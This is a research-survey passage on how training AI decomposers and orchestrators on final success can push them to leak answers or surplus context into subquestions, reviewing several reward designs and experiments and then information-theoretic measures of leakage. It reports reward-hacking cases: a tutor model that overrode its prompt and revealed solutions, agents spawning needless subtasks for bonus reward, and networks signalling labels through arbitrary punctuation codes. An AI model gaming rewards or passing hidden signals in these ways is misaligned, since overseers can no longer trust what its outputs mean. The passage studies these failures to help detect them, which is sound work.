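A reward can also penalise length. The reward in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds several terms to the one for a correct answer, including an efficiency term partly based on length. In the three-subquestion example, surplus context is worth 0.217 of a correct answer, so a length penalty would favour clean wording only if it exceeded that amount and counted the words in the subquestions. Such a penalty works better against long copies than against hints, because a hint like "It was probably before 1883"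 adds only a few words.

Short context windows have a similar bias. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with a window of 32,000 tokens on documents of at least 55,000 tokens, so no agent could receive a whole document. At one stage of training, the main agent briefly learned to print the entire input and ran out of space in its window, then went back to splitting the input up. The limit applied to the document, but the question about it is far shorter and would fit easily into every delegated task.

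### Agents that learn to send very little

*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents trained on joint success tend to send little more information than the task requires, which seems to contradict the argument. This evidence comes from a comparable pair of models, small neural networks trained from scratch, rather than from decomposers.

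Kharitonov and colleagues studied a game in which a Sender sees an 8-bit number and a Receiver sees only its last k bits. The Sender sends a single symbol, and the Receiver has to output the whole number. The Receiver is missing 8 − k bits, so the message must carry at least that many, but it could carry all 8. They measured the entropy of the messages, which is the average number of bits they carry. In successful runs, entropy stayed close to the minimum, falling during training if it started above and rising if it started below.

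In the second game, the Sender saw a pair of handwritten digits and the Receiver had to name the group the pair belonged to. There were between 2 and 100 groups, so naming one took between 1 and about 6.6 bits, depending on the number of groups. The channel could carry 10 bits, but the messages again tended to stay near the minimum.

A decomposer might behave differently. Once the Receiver has the missing bits, it can answer perfectly, so more information can't improve its answers. An executor that is already reliable is in a similar position, but one that is right only 80% of the time could still do better with more information.

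The networks also had to invent their code. Kharitonov and colleagues think part of the effect comes from the difficulty of coordinating the two agents, since the Receiver must learn to interpret every extra distinction the Sender makes. Language models already share English, so a decomposer can add a clause that an executor understands at once.

Most importantly, a message can carry few bits and still contain the whole answer. In the digit game, Kharitonov and colleagues think the Sender probably classified the images itself and passed on the label, which is the answer and is shorter than a description of the digits. The answer to a yes/no parent question is a single bit. A tendency towards short messages would therefore discourage a decomposer from copying out the parent question, but might encourage it to send the answer instead.

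The one exception came when the Receiver could already see the whole number and needed no information from the messages, which still carried a good deal. When the researchers shuffled the messages so that they no longer matched the numbers, performance didn't change, so the Receiver had been ignoring them. Likewise, training gives a decomposer no reason to remove surplus context that its executors ignore, as long as the extra text isn't penalised and doesn't make the final answers worse.

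### Rewards for writing subquestions

Researchers have published several reward formulas for training decomposers. The claims below about which wording would score well are inferences from those formulas, except where the researchers report what their models wrote.

Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, built an early system called DaSLaM. A 13-billion-parameter decomposer reads a question along with a larger model's first attempt at it, then writes subquestions for the larger model to answer. Its reward is the sum of five terms:

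- the number of distinct nouns and numbers in the subquestions, divided by the number in the parent question;
- how well each subanswer fits its subquestion;
- how closely the order of arithmetic operations matches a model solution;
- whether the reasoning comes closer to the model solution than it did without the subquestions; and
- 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

The first term directly rewards repeating the parent question's details. Subquestions that mention all of its nouns and numbers earn 1, as much as a correct final answer. The term was meant to ensure that the subquestions covered the problem, and a decomposer could spread the details over several of them. But a verbatim copy of the parent question also earns 1.

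DaSLaM's executor appears to see more than its subquestions. In one worked example, a good worker paints a house in 12 hours and a bad worker takes 36. The first subquestion asks how many good workers could paint it in 3 hours and gives neither figure, yet the executor uses both in its answer. A subquestion that repeated these details would therefore have told it nothing new. Rewarding final answers would do more damage in a system whose executors saw only their subquestions. Juneja and colleagues penalised the decomposer for drifting from its version before reinforcement learning, but left limiting its tokens to future work.

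Their next system, *LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024), trained the decomposer on a third model's assessment of each subanswer, with no reward for the final answer. A subanswer with no mistakes earns +1. The penalty is 0.15 for a conceptual or procedural mistake, 0.05 for a calculation mistake and 0.2 for a misunderstood subquestion. The reward formula also discounts later subquestions.

This step-level reward still favours fuller wording if it makes subanswers more reliable. Suppose surplus context raises the executor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90, and all of its mistakes are misunderstandings. The expected reward for a subquestion, before discounting, rises from 0.76 to 0.88. Replacing outcome reward with a reward for each step therefore doesn't remove the pressure towards fuller wording, unless someone also checks how the subquestion led to its result. The researchers included no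 penalty for overfull wording, and their executor also saw the earlier subquestions and answers.

As part of a method called A²D, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer with a reward much closer to pure outcome reward. The decomposer writes subquestions, and another model then tries the parent question several times with the subquestions as guidance. The decomposer earns 1 if at least one attempt is right and the subquestions are in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The format check only looks for a marker that introduces a subquestion, followed by text.

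Scoring the best of several attempts changes how much fuller guidance raises the reward. If guidance raises the chance of success on one attempt from 0.512 to 0.729, it raises the chance of at least one success in four attempts only from 0.943 to 0.995. On hard problems, fuller guidance helps more when there are several attempts, provided the decomposer has useful information to include. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 on one attempt becomes a rise from 0.078 to 0.185 over four.

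Chen and colleagues examined their decomposer's subquestions on four sets of mathematics problems. It wrote an average of about two per problem, totalling 50 to 60 tokens. None contained phrases such as "Answer is", and those in a published example are vague prompts to use set theory and write down equations. Outcome reward evidently doesn't always produce long or explicit subquestions. But the model receiving them already had the parent question, so the decomposer couldn't help by repeating it. The search for phrases would also miss a solution stated without one.

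### Rewards for delegating

Newer systems train a model to delegate whole tasks, and they often reward delegation itself. This gives the model another way to gain reward by writing fuller instructions.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can split a task among many subagents working in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, it can create up to 100 of them. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

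λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Kimi explains that the first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, so that it doesn't settle into doing everything alone. The middle part rewards it for subtasks the subagents complete. Without that reward, the orchestrator could raise its score by creating subagents that achieve nothing. The last part measures success on the whole task. The developers gradually change the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training.

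An orchestrator can raise r_finish by delegating tasks that are easier to complete, and it can make a task easier by telling the subagent more. The extra information also raises the term for overall success if it improves the result. The subagents are frozen at first, so early improvement has to come from the orchestrator, including from what it tells them. None of the three terms distinguishes a useful subtask from one that already contains its answer. According to the survey, the full details of the algorithm aren't public.

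In Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), the same model fills every role. An agent can launch copies of itself on subtasks, and those copies can launch more. Gandhi and colleagues give each agent this reward:

own success + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeed)

λ was 0.4 for questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and 0 in the main runs on a crafting game and on web research.

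With λ at 0.4, the reward in the three-subquestion example is 0.512 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.832 for clean wording and 0.729 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 1.089 for fuller wording. The bonus widens the gap from 0.217 to 0.257. Even if the surplus context didn't improve the final answer, it would still add 0.04 to the reward by making the subtasks succeed more often. A subtask is easiest when its instructions include the answer, and an agent that delegated only such subtasks would receive the full 0.4 bonus.

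Gandhi and colleagues saw a related problem when they based a bonus on the number of successful subtasks. The agent learned to launch many easy and unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Training stayed stable when they based the bonus on the share of subtasks that succeeded. This removes the reward for creating more subtasks, but an agent can still raise the share by making each subtask easier.

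Their web-research runs have a second safeguard that relates more closely to wording. Another model judges whether each subagent succeeded, and it is told to fail a subagent that keeps forwarding nearly all of its own goal to others, even if the final answer is right. Slightly rewording the goal earns no credit. This should discourage agents from passing a task down unchanged, but it wouldn't catch an agent that delegated a small, distinct task and added the full parent question as background. The main agent's judge has a milder instruction to penalise delegated tasks that aren't meaningful or useful.

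The crafting game leaves less room for leakage, because an agent delegates by listing items and quantities. But it can also add a free-text note, and the reward doesn't limit the note's contents. Gandhi and colleagues report how deep the delegation went and how much of it ran in parallel, but they don't analyse what the delegated goals or notes contained.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, built a system called SERA on the same design and added a reward for decomposition. They treat the agents working on a problem as a tree, in which a leaf is an agent that delegates nothing further. The reward for a delegation is:

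success on the whole task × (leaves under this delegation ÷ all leaves in the tree)

They apply this reward only to the tokens that state the delegated goal, so it trains the goal's wording more directly than any other reward described here.

Suppose the main agent splits a task among three subagents, and each does its part without delegating further. If the task succeeds, each delegation earns 1/3. If the main agent instead gives the whole task to one subagent, that delegation covers every leaf and earns 1. In an even mix of the two approaches where every attempt succeeds, the average reward is 2/3. The single delegation has an advantage of +1/3, and each of the three smaller ones has −1/3.

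Handing off the whole task can earn more on this term even if it succeeds less often than a three-way split. If the split succeeds 90% of the time, the hand-off only has to succeed more than 30% of the time to earn more. An agent that hands off the whole task also has to state all of it, so its subquestion amounts to a full copy of the task.

Other parts of SERA's training discourage this. Only 2 of every 20 updates use the decomposition reward, while 16 train agents to carry out their tasks. Each agent also has just 20 steps, so a subagent with too large a task may run out. Adding the decomposition reward raised average success by 4.8 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.5 on the other, which gives no sign that agents were usually handing over the whole task. Still, Lyu and colleagues describe no safeguard against this and don't report the text of the delegated goals.

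Feedback from executors can also push decomposers towards fuller subquestions, even when no formula rewards delegation. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, a subagent can pause its work and ask the orchestrator for a clearer goal, more context, different tools or a larger budget. If a model judges that the request exposes a fault in the original instructions, training uses the request to improve how the orchestrator delegates. The subagents' prompt tells them to consider asking when they meet an obstacle they can't resolve themselves. A subagent that lacks context will often meet one, but a subagent that has been told too much can usually carry on, so the orchestrator is likely to get far more feedback about missing context than about surplus context.

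## What experiments show about training on final success

Researchers could test the incentive directly by training a decomposer on outcome reward while forbidding surplus context, then comparing its subquestions with a reference decomposer's. Published experiments cover parts of this test. Some train decomposers but allow them to pass the whole problem along. One forbids something much like leakage and counts how often it happens, but its models are a tutor and a student.

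### Decomposers trained on final answers

In the experiment closest to a direct test, *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve competition mathematics problems by delegating. A main agent, the decomposer, reads the problem and writes up to three tasks in each of two rounds. Each task goes to a subagent, the executor, which sees only that task. The main agent and subagents all run the same model.

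The instructions describe six ways to delegate. The main agent can split the problem into subproblems, ask several subagents to solve the whole problem independently, or give each one a different method for solving it. It can also ask them to check a candidate answer, check the steps behind it, or resolve a disagreement between candidates.

The model was first trained to imitate successful runs by two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and then trained on outcome reward. On 238 competition problems, its accuracy with delegation was 16.2% before training, 39.9% after imitation and 47.3% after outcome reward. Its accuracy without delegation barely changed, from 37.1% to 36.4%, so the improvement came from better delegation.

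Li and colleagues had another model label the main agent's strategies. After training, the main agent split competition problems much less often. The two alternatives to splitting both put the whole problem into the subagent's task, so subagents probably received the full parent question more often, as we would expect if rewarding final success encourages context leakage.

Outcome reward may not be the cause, though. The larger models had split the problem in only 21.9% and 26.0% of their successful runs, so the small model could have learned not to split by imitating them. Many competition problems also don't divide neatly, so handing over the whole problem may be the better choice. Li and colleagues built some test problems to reward particular strategies, for example by joining two unrelated questions and asking for the sum of their answers. The trained model still split these problems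 often.

Handing over the whole problem was also allowed, since the instructions require the main agent to include "the complete problem or all relevant context" in every task. The labels describe strategies, not wording, so giving out a subproblem would count as splitting with or without a hint attached.

The trained agent also tended to use its second round for checking. The instructions require a task that checks an answer to state that answer, so the subagent receives the expected result.

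*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) shows a little of how a trained model words its subtasks. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes subtasks for much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each subtask, it chooses a worker and decides which earlier results to show it. A plan receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if the software can't read the plan. Training took only 200 updates and included no penalty for drifting from the original model.

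Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but didn't use verification. Near the end, it gave more targeted instructions, assigned some workers to plan, told workers to share their reasoning, and had others check the results. Nielsen and colleagues show this with examples but don't measure how much of the parent question the subtasks contain.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which chose each worker about as often as the larger version did. The larger version still did better on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to better-written instructions. If so, wording alone can change the reward, as it must for outcome reward to push the wording towards fuller subtasks.

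In one published subtask, a worker must find an efficient way to count the "complete subarrays" of an array. The parent question defines that term, but the subtask doesn't. Unless the worker could also see the parent question, the subtask lacked needed context. As with Chen and colleagues' decomposer, training on final answers hadn't led the decomposer to put too much into the subtask.

Full copies of the original question also occur without such training. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave several models a tool for reading parts of a long document and another for launching a new instance of themselves on a subtask. Before any training with these tools, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a Qwen model sometimes passed on the exact original question. This is another reason to compare a trained decomposer with a reference decomposer.

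Sandlund then taught the Qwen model to delegate by having it imitate worked demonstrations. Adding reinforcement learning, with another model judging the subagents' work, made the agent settle on simpler strategies that lowered its overall performance. Sandlund doesn't describe the wording of the subtasks, but the result shows that training on success can also make delegation worse.

Some systems instruct the main agent to write comprehensive briefs from the start. One example is *SearchSwarm* (2026), a research system whose subagents see only their briefs. If such briefs grew longer during training, the main agent might just be following its instructions more closely. To measure leakage, researchers need a task in which the decomposer is clearly instructed to withhold something.

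### Tutors trained on student success

Tutoring is such a task, because a tutor should help a student solve a problem without giving away the solution. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to tutor another. The tutor and student models are comparable to a decomposer and its executors, but they are not the same setup.

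The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stayed fixed. Both saw a mathematics problem and discussed it for up to 16 turns. The student then attempted the problem eight times, and the share of correct attempts became the tutor's main reward. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its manner suited a teacher. If any judgment was unfavourable, the tutor lost a penalty λ:

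reward = share of the student's attempts that are right − λ × (1 if a judge objects, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0, the researchers trained the tutor only on student success, apart from small rewards and penalties for format and length. They then tested each tutor on 500 new problems. They measured how much the conversation raised the student's solve rate, and a model from a different family judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

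| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training the tutor on success alone roughly tripled the rate of leaked solutions and gave the largest gain of any trained version. The tutor's prompt explicitly prohibited revealing the answer, but the reward overrode that instruction after about 300 updates. A decomposer could plausibly learn to give hints in the same way, even if its prompt forbids them.

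In one published conversation, the tutor trained with no penalty works through an equation case by case and states the final answer before the student has written anything. This closely resembles a decomposer solving the parent question and then dictating the answer. The gap in ability also favoured dictation, since the tutor could solve about 66% of the problems alone and the student about 25%. A gain of 36.2 points takes the student to roughly 60%, not far below the tutor's own level, as expected if the student were mostly copying.

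Much of the gain didn't depend on leaking, however. With λ at 0.5, the tutor leaked slightly less often than the untrained model but raised the student's solve rate by 30.9 points, compared with 11.3 for the untrained model. That is nearly four-fifths of the improvement from training on success alone. A tutor can evidently learn a lot about helping without giving the solution away, and the same may be true of decomposers. If so, a rise in accuracy after outcome training isn't by itself a sign of leakage.

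The penalty's effect is uneven. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 leaked less than those trained with λ = 1.0 or 1.25, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little. But the jump from 29.3% to 89.5% is far too large to dismiss this way.

The leak rate also depends on what the judge counts as a leak. Its instructions include both stating the answer and solving the key steps without involving the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with low penalties sometimes used fragments of the answer instead, such as asking the student to work out 2 + 3.

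One of their examples of good tutoring shows how hard such judgments are. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor tells the student that the answer would have been 81, says it isn't giving the answer away, and then praises the student for repeating 81. The researchers present this as guidance that doesn't directly give the answer, even though the tutor states an incorrect answer.

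Without any tutor training, Qwen2.5-72B leaked solutions in 61.0% of conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter version leaked them about half as often. A researcher who compared a trained decomposer with a weaker reference decomposer could therefore mistake a difference in ability for an effect of the reward.

Like a decomposer, the tutor reads the whole problem, writes messages to a model with fixed weights, and earns reward when that model's work leads to the right answer. The main difference is that the student already has the problem. The tutor gains nothing by repeating it, so the experiment can't show whether outcome reward would lead a decomposer to add background or copy the parent question. The tutor leaked the solution, which corresponds to a decomposer putting its own guess into a subquestion.

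The student also replies to the tutor, which can then adjust its help, and the student writes the final answer. An executor usually gets one message and supplies one piece of the answer. A leaked guess about that piece may help less than a leaked solution to the whole problem, so the effect may not be the same size with executors.

### Subgoals that suit the executor

Outcome training can also move a decomposer away from an endorsed decomposition without adding surplus context. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, using a decomposer that writes lists of numbers instead of English questions.

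The system has to find a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. For example, if the input is the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 and the output is 14, 4, a suitable program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The decomposer predicts the list after the next step, called a subgoal, which here is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A separate network, the synthesizer, acts as the executor and writes an operation that turns the current list into the subgoal. When the system is solving a task, the synthesizer sees the subgoal but not the final output.

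The standard way to train such a decomposer is to have it imitate the subgoals of a known correct program. These annotated subgoals play the part of an endorsed decomposition. Zenkner and colleagues kept this imitation and added a reward based on a frozen synthesizer. For each subgoal the decomposer proposes, they measure the probability that the synthesizer gives to the annotated operation:

reward = −(cross-entropy of the synthesizer on the annotated operation)

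The reward is the negative cross-entropy, so it rises with the probability that the synthesizer assigns to the correct operation. Training compares the reward for a randomly sampled subgoal with the reward for the decomposer's current most likely subgoal. Suppose the correct operation is a single token, and its probability is 0.50 given the sampled subgoal and 0.25 given the other. The rewards are then about −0.69 and −1.39, and the difference of +0.69 makes the decomposer more likely to produce the sampled subgoal.

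This method scores each step against a known program, regardless of whether the whole task succeeds, so it isn't strictly outcome reward. But it does reward the decomposer for whatever helps its executor, whether or not the subgoal matches the annotated one.

The table compares decomposers trained by imitation alone with those that also received this reward. Deepcoder and Lambdabeam are sets of list-processing tasks. The longer programs have one more step than any in training.

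| Test | Subgoals matching the annotation | Steps with the annotated operation | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | 79.2% → 31.7% | 73.0% → 87.2% | 66.5% → 73.6% |
| Deepcoder, longer programs | 63.3% → 21.5% | 64.3% → 79.8% | 33.3% → 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam | 69.9% → 33.7% | 54.2% → 61.9% | 58.5% → 64.9% |
| Lambdabeam, longer programs | 48.5% → 21.4% | 41.3% → 49.0% | 28.5% → 32.5% |

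In every test, the decomposer trained with the reward matched the annotated subgoals less than half as often as the one trained without it, but solved more tasks. Zenkner and colleagues also tried text-processing tasks in which the order of the steps is fixed. There the reward made no difference, and both decomposers solved 94.1% of ordinary tasks. The gains elsewhere therefore probably came from choosing different steps.

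The annotated subgoals themselves worked well. When the researchers gave the correct ones directly to the synthesizer, the system solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. The reward helped a decomposer that couldn't reproduce those subgoals reliably. It also led to solutions for some tasks that the system failed when given the annotated subgoals, about 63 of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam.

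A subgoal that differs from the annotation isn't necessarily leaking anything, because a task can have several good decompositions. But the figures for longer programs are consistent with a simple kind of leakage, in which the decomposer passes on the task's final output as its subgoal. Zenkner and colleagues didn't test for this. Before freezing the synthesizer, they trained it to write the next operation from the current inputs and the task's final output, so a decomposer that leaked in this way would be giving the synthesizer the kind of input it had learned from.

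The longer programs all have five steps, and only the last step's annotated subgoal is the final output. A decomposer that always passed on the final output would match the annotation about 20% of the time, and the trained decomposers matched it 21.5% and 21.4% of the time. The similarity may be a coincidence. In one published example, the trained decomposer correctly proposes the annotated first step, so it doesn't always pass on the final output. Counting the proposed subgoals that equal the final output would show how often it does.

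The researchers also trained decomposers without imitation, using only the synthesizer's feedback. Agreement with the annotated subgoals fell to between 2% and 9% during training, but the synthesizer still wrote the annotated operation for 58% to 60% of steps on the Deepcoder training tasks. The subgoals therefore often led the frozen synthesizer to the right operation even though they were almost never the right intermediate lists.

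This didn't carry over to new tasks. In a test of a single training run, the system solved fewer than 20% of them. Keeping the decomposer close to the endorsed subgoals preserved their meaning, and the system evidently also needed this to solve unfamiliar problems. The Conductor had no such constraint and still wrote readable subtasks, but it started as a fluent language model and trained for only 200 updates, whereas these decomposers were small networks trained from scratch.

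In a smaller experiment, Zenkner and colleagues applied the full method to Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model. The model initially solved 56 of 200 tasks. Further imitation alone raised that to 61, while imitation with the synthesizer's reward raised it to 69. This was also a single training run, and the subgoals were still lists, so it doesn't show how the reward would affect subquestions written in English.

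### When the executor is trained too

The experiments with tutors and subgoals froze the model that received the messages. If the receiver is also trained, it can learn to rely on surplus context, as in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Earlier work demonstrated this with neural module networks, which answer a question by running a chain of small networks, each meant to do one simple job.

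Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules do their intended jobs. Their system classifies a sentence about two photographs as true or false. For "All the dogs are black", one module should find the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count each group so that the totals can be compared. A fixed program specifies which modules to run and which words each one gets. Training rewards only a correct final verdict, except where the researchers also supervise individual steps.

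Isolation failed here because the system turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. In a sentence about a red car, a module assigned the word "car" can therefore pick up "red" as well. It may then find only the red cars and leave nothing for the next module to do. The final verdict can still be right, but the record of the steps is misleading.

In one case, a module assigned the word "llamas" found none in a photograph that contained some. The sentence mentioned eating, and the researchers suspect the module was looking for llamas that were eating. When they recomputed the numbers representing the word without the rest of the sentence, the module found the llamas.

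To measure this systematically, they marked the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. They scored the modules with F1, which combines the share of selected objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that are selected. A perfect F1 score is 1, but the system could choose only from a list of candidate regions, so the highest score it could reach was 0.89.

| Version of the system | Accuracy | Faithfulness of modules (F1) |
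|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Removing the context lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33. The modules found more of the objects they should have found, which would be expected if they no longer selected only cars that were red or llamas that were eating. They also selected more wrong objects, so faithfulness improved only slightly overall.

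The pretrained modules had first learned their tasks from separate questions with known correct objects. Pretraining alone raised faithfulness to 0.36, and removing the context as well raised it to 0.47, which is still far from reliable. Limiting a module's input therefore helped more once the module had learned how to use the words it was given.

The flexible counting module is an example of a later step with too much access. It could use the image features directly, so it didn't have to rely on the modules before it. In one case, it correctly counted three objects although the finding module's output was meaningless. Of the module networks, the one with this counting module had the highest accuracy and the lowest faithfulness.

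More faithful modules didn't consistently generalise better. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the image system on simpler programs and tested it on longer ones or new combinations of modules, the least faithful version tended to do best. They also trained a separate system for text on questions involving maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the individual modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100. But that supervision also trained the modules directly on their tasks, so the gain may not have come from greater faithfulness.

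These results support Ought's objection that training a whole system on its results changes what the parts mean. They are weaker evidence about how decomposers write subquestions, because no model in the image system chose what information the modules received. The program was fixed, and the extra context came through the word representations. The experiment shows that executors trained on final success will use available extra context, even when it makes their stated job meaningless.

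*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure in a system where one network does choose the other's input. A selector picks words from a text, such as a product review. A predictor receives only those words and labels the text, for instance as positive or negative. Training rewards both networks for correct labels, in the hope that the selected words will explain the prediction.

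The selector can work out the label itself and signal it through an arbitrary choice, such as picking a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. The predictor learns the code and gives the right label, even though the selected text does nothing to explain it. Yu and colleagues called this degeneration. The selector and predictor are only comparable to a decomposer and executor, but a decomposer that has already solved the parent question could signal its answer in the same way.

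A frozen executor can't learn such a code, but some newer systems train both the decomposer and the executor. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its research subagents together with shared weights, and trains the main agent on the overall research outcome. In principle, agents trained this way could develop conventions that a person reading the subquestions would miss.

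## Measuring a subquestion's information in bits

A leak judge can detect whether a message gives away a solution, but it doesn't measure how much information a hint gives compared with a sentence of background. Information theory measures both in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The methods in this section come from research on written explanations, summaries and other text, and none of the experiments measured a decomposer's subquestions.

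### From eight questions to one

Suppose a decomposer receives one of eight equally likely parent questions. Each asks whether one of two Scottish bridges (the present Tay Rail Bridge or the Forth Bridge) opened before one of two other bridges (the Brooklyn Bridge or London's Tower Bridge), and ends with either "I think it did" or "I think it didn't". Before reading anything, a reader should give each question a probability of 1/8.

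The mutual information between parent question and subquestion is the average amount by which reading the subquestion reduces uncertainty about the parent question:

I(parent; sub) = H(parent) − H(parent | sub)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 3 bits for eight equally likely questions and 2 bits for four. For one particular parent question and subquestion, the corresponding quantity is the pointwise mutual information:

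log₂ p(parent | sub) − log₂ p(parent)

The clean subquestion, "In what year did the present Tay Rail Bridge in Scotland open?", fits four of the eight parent questions, so it reveals log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/8) = 1 bit. A full copy of the parent question fits only one and reveals 3 bits.

The clean subquestion's 1 bit comes from needed context. Surplus information is what the actual wording reveals to a reader who already has a clean reference subquestion:

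I(parent; sub | clean) = H(parent | clean) − H(parent | sub, clean)

For a single case, this becomes log₂ p(parent | sub, clean) − log₂ p(parent | clean).

| Subquestion about the Tay bridge | Parent questions that fit | Information | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Adds that the date is for a comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Full copy of the parent question | 1 | 3 bits | 2 bits |

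Subtracting the clean subquestion's information from the actual subquestion's gives the correct surplus in this table, but it fails if the decomposer leaves something out while adding something else. For example, "In what year did the Scottish bridge open? It is for a comparison with the Brooklyn Bridge" fits four parent questions, so it reveals 1 bit, and subtraction gives a surplus of zero. But a reader who already has the clean reference can use this subquestion to narrow four parent questions down to two, so the surplus is 1 bit.

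Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) made this distinction in *Conditional probing*, a study of what the layers of a language model encode. When they subtracted a baseline, information about parts of speech seemed to decay in the later layers of the model RoBERTa. When they instead gave the baseline to both predictors they were comparing, they found that only the information already available from the word itself decays.

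### Information about the final answer

A subquestion can also reveal the answer to the parent question:

log₂ p(answer | sub) − log₂ p(answer)

If a hint raises a reader's probability for the correct yes/no answer from 0.5 to 0.9, it conveys log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If it misleadingly lowers that probability to 0.1, it conveys about −2.32 bits. Such hints convey 0.53 bits on average if they are right nine times out of ten.

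A yes/no answer contains at most one bit of information on average, while the text of a long parent question can easily contain dozens. Leaked answers and leaked background need separate scores, because in a combined score even a little leaked background would make a leaked answer hard to detect.

It also helps to separate the decomposer's own work from the text it was given. To do this, a tester can show the reader the parent question and the clean reference, and measure what the actual subquestion adds:

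log₂ p(answer | sub, clean, parent) − log₂ p(answer | clean, parent)

Copying the parent question now adds nothing, because the reader already has it. An answer that the decomposer worked out and dictated still counts.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) similarly defines the usefulness of a chain of reasoning as the information it adds about the answer once the question is known. It estimates this step by step from the model's average uncertainty over the answer's tokens. This estimate would need to be changed to measure leakage, because uncertainty also falls when the model becomes confident in the wrong token. Using the probability of a specified answer instead avoids this problem.

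### Why the ideal reader is the wrong one

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the decomposer's habits could learn from a subquestion. Such a reader can learn things that an executor can't. For example, if a decomposer wrote "in what year" for one parent question and "in which year" for another, this reader could tell from the wording which question the decomposer had received, but an ordinary executor wouldn't notice the difference.

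If the ideal reader can see the parent question, the measure has the opposite fault. A well-posed mathematics problem determines its own answer, so a reader with unlimited computing power already knows the answer and learns nothing when the decomposer states it in a subquestion. The subquestion then carries zero bits of information about the answer, even if a real executor could never have solved the problem.

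*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reader with a computationally limited one. It gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, although nobody without the key can practically use it.

Their measure, V-information or usable information, starts with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f turns an input x into probabilities for the possible values of a target y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

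H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

(Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound, in case no rule reaches the minimum.) Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader receives X instead of an empty input ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The reader must be free to ignore an input, as in Blackwell's argument. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

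Under Shannon's definition, processing a message cannot increase its information about something else, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. A decomposer that solves the parent question and passes on the result likewise increases the information its executors can use.

The surplus from the hint "It was probably before 1883" depends on what the reader knows. Suppose the decomposer bases the hint on the asker's guess, as in the earlier example. A reader who knows when the Brooklyn Bridge opened can identify both the comparison and the guess, so the surplus is 2 bits. A reader who doesn't know can identify only the guess, so the surplus is 1 bit.

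Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single cases. They fine-tune one copy of a model to predict the target from the input, and another to predict it from an empty string. They then compare the two on a case that neither saw in training:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model that receives the input, and g is the model that doesn't. The result is negative when the input makes the correct target seem less likely, but in theory the average over the whole distribution can't be negative.

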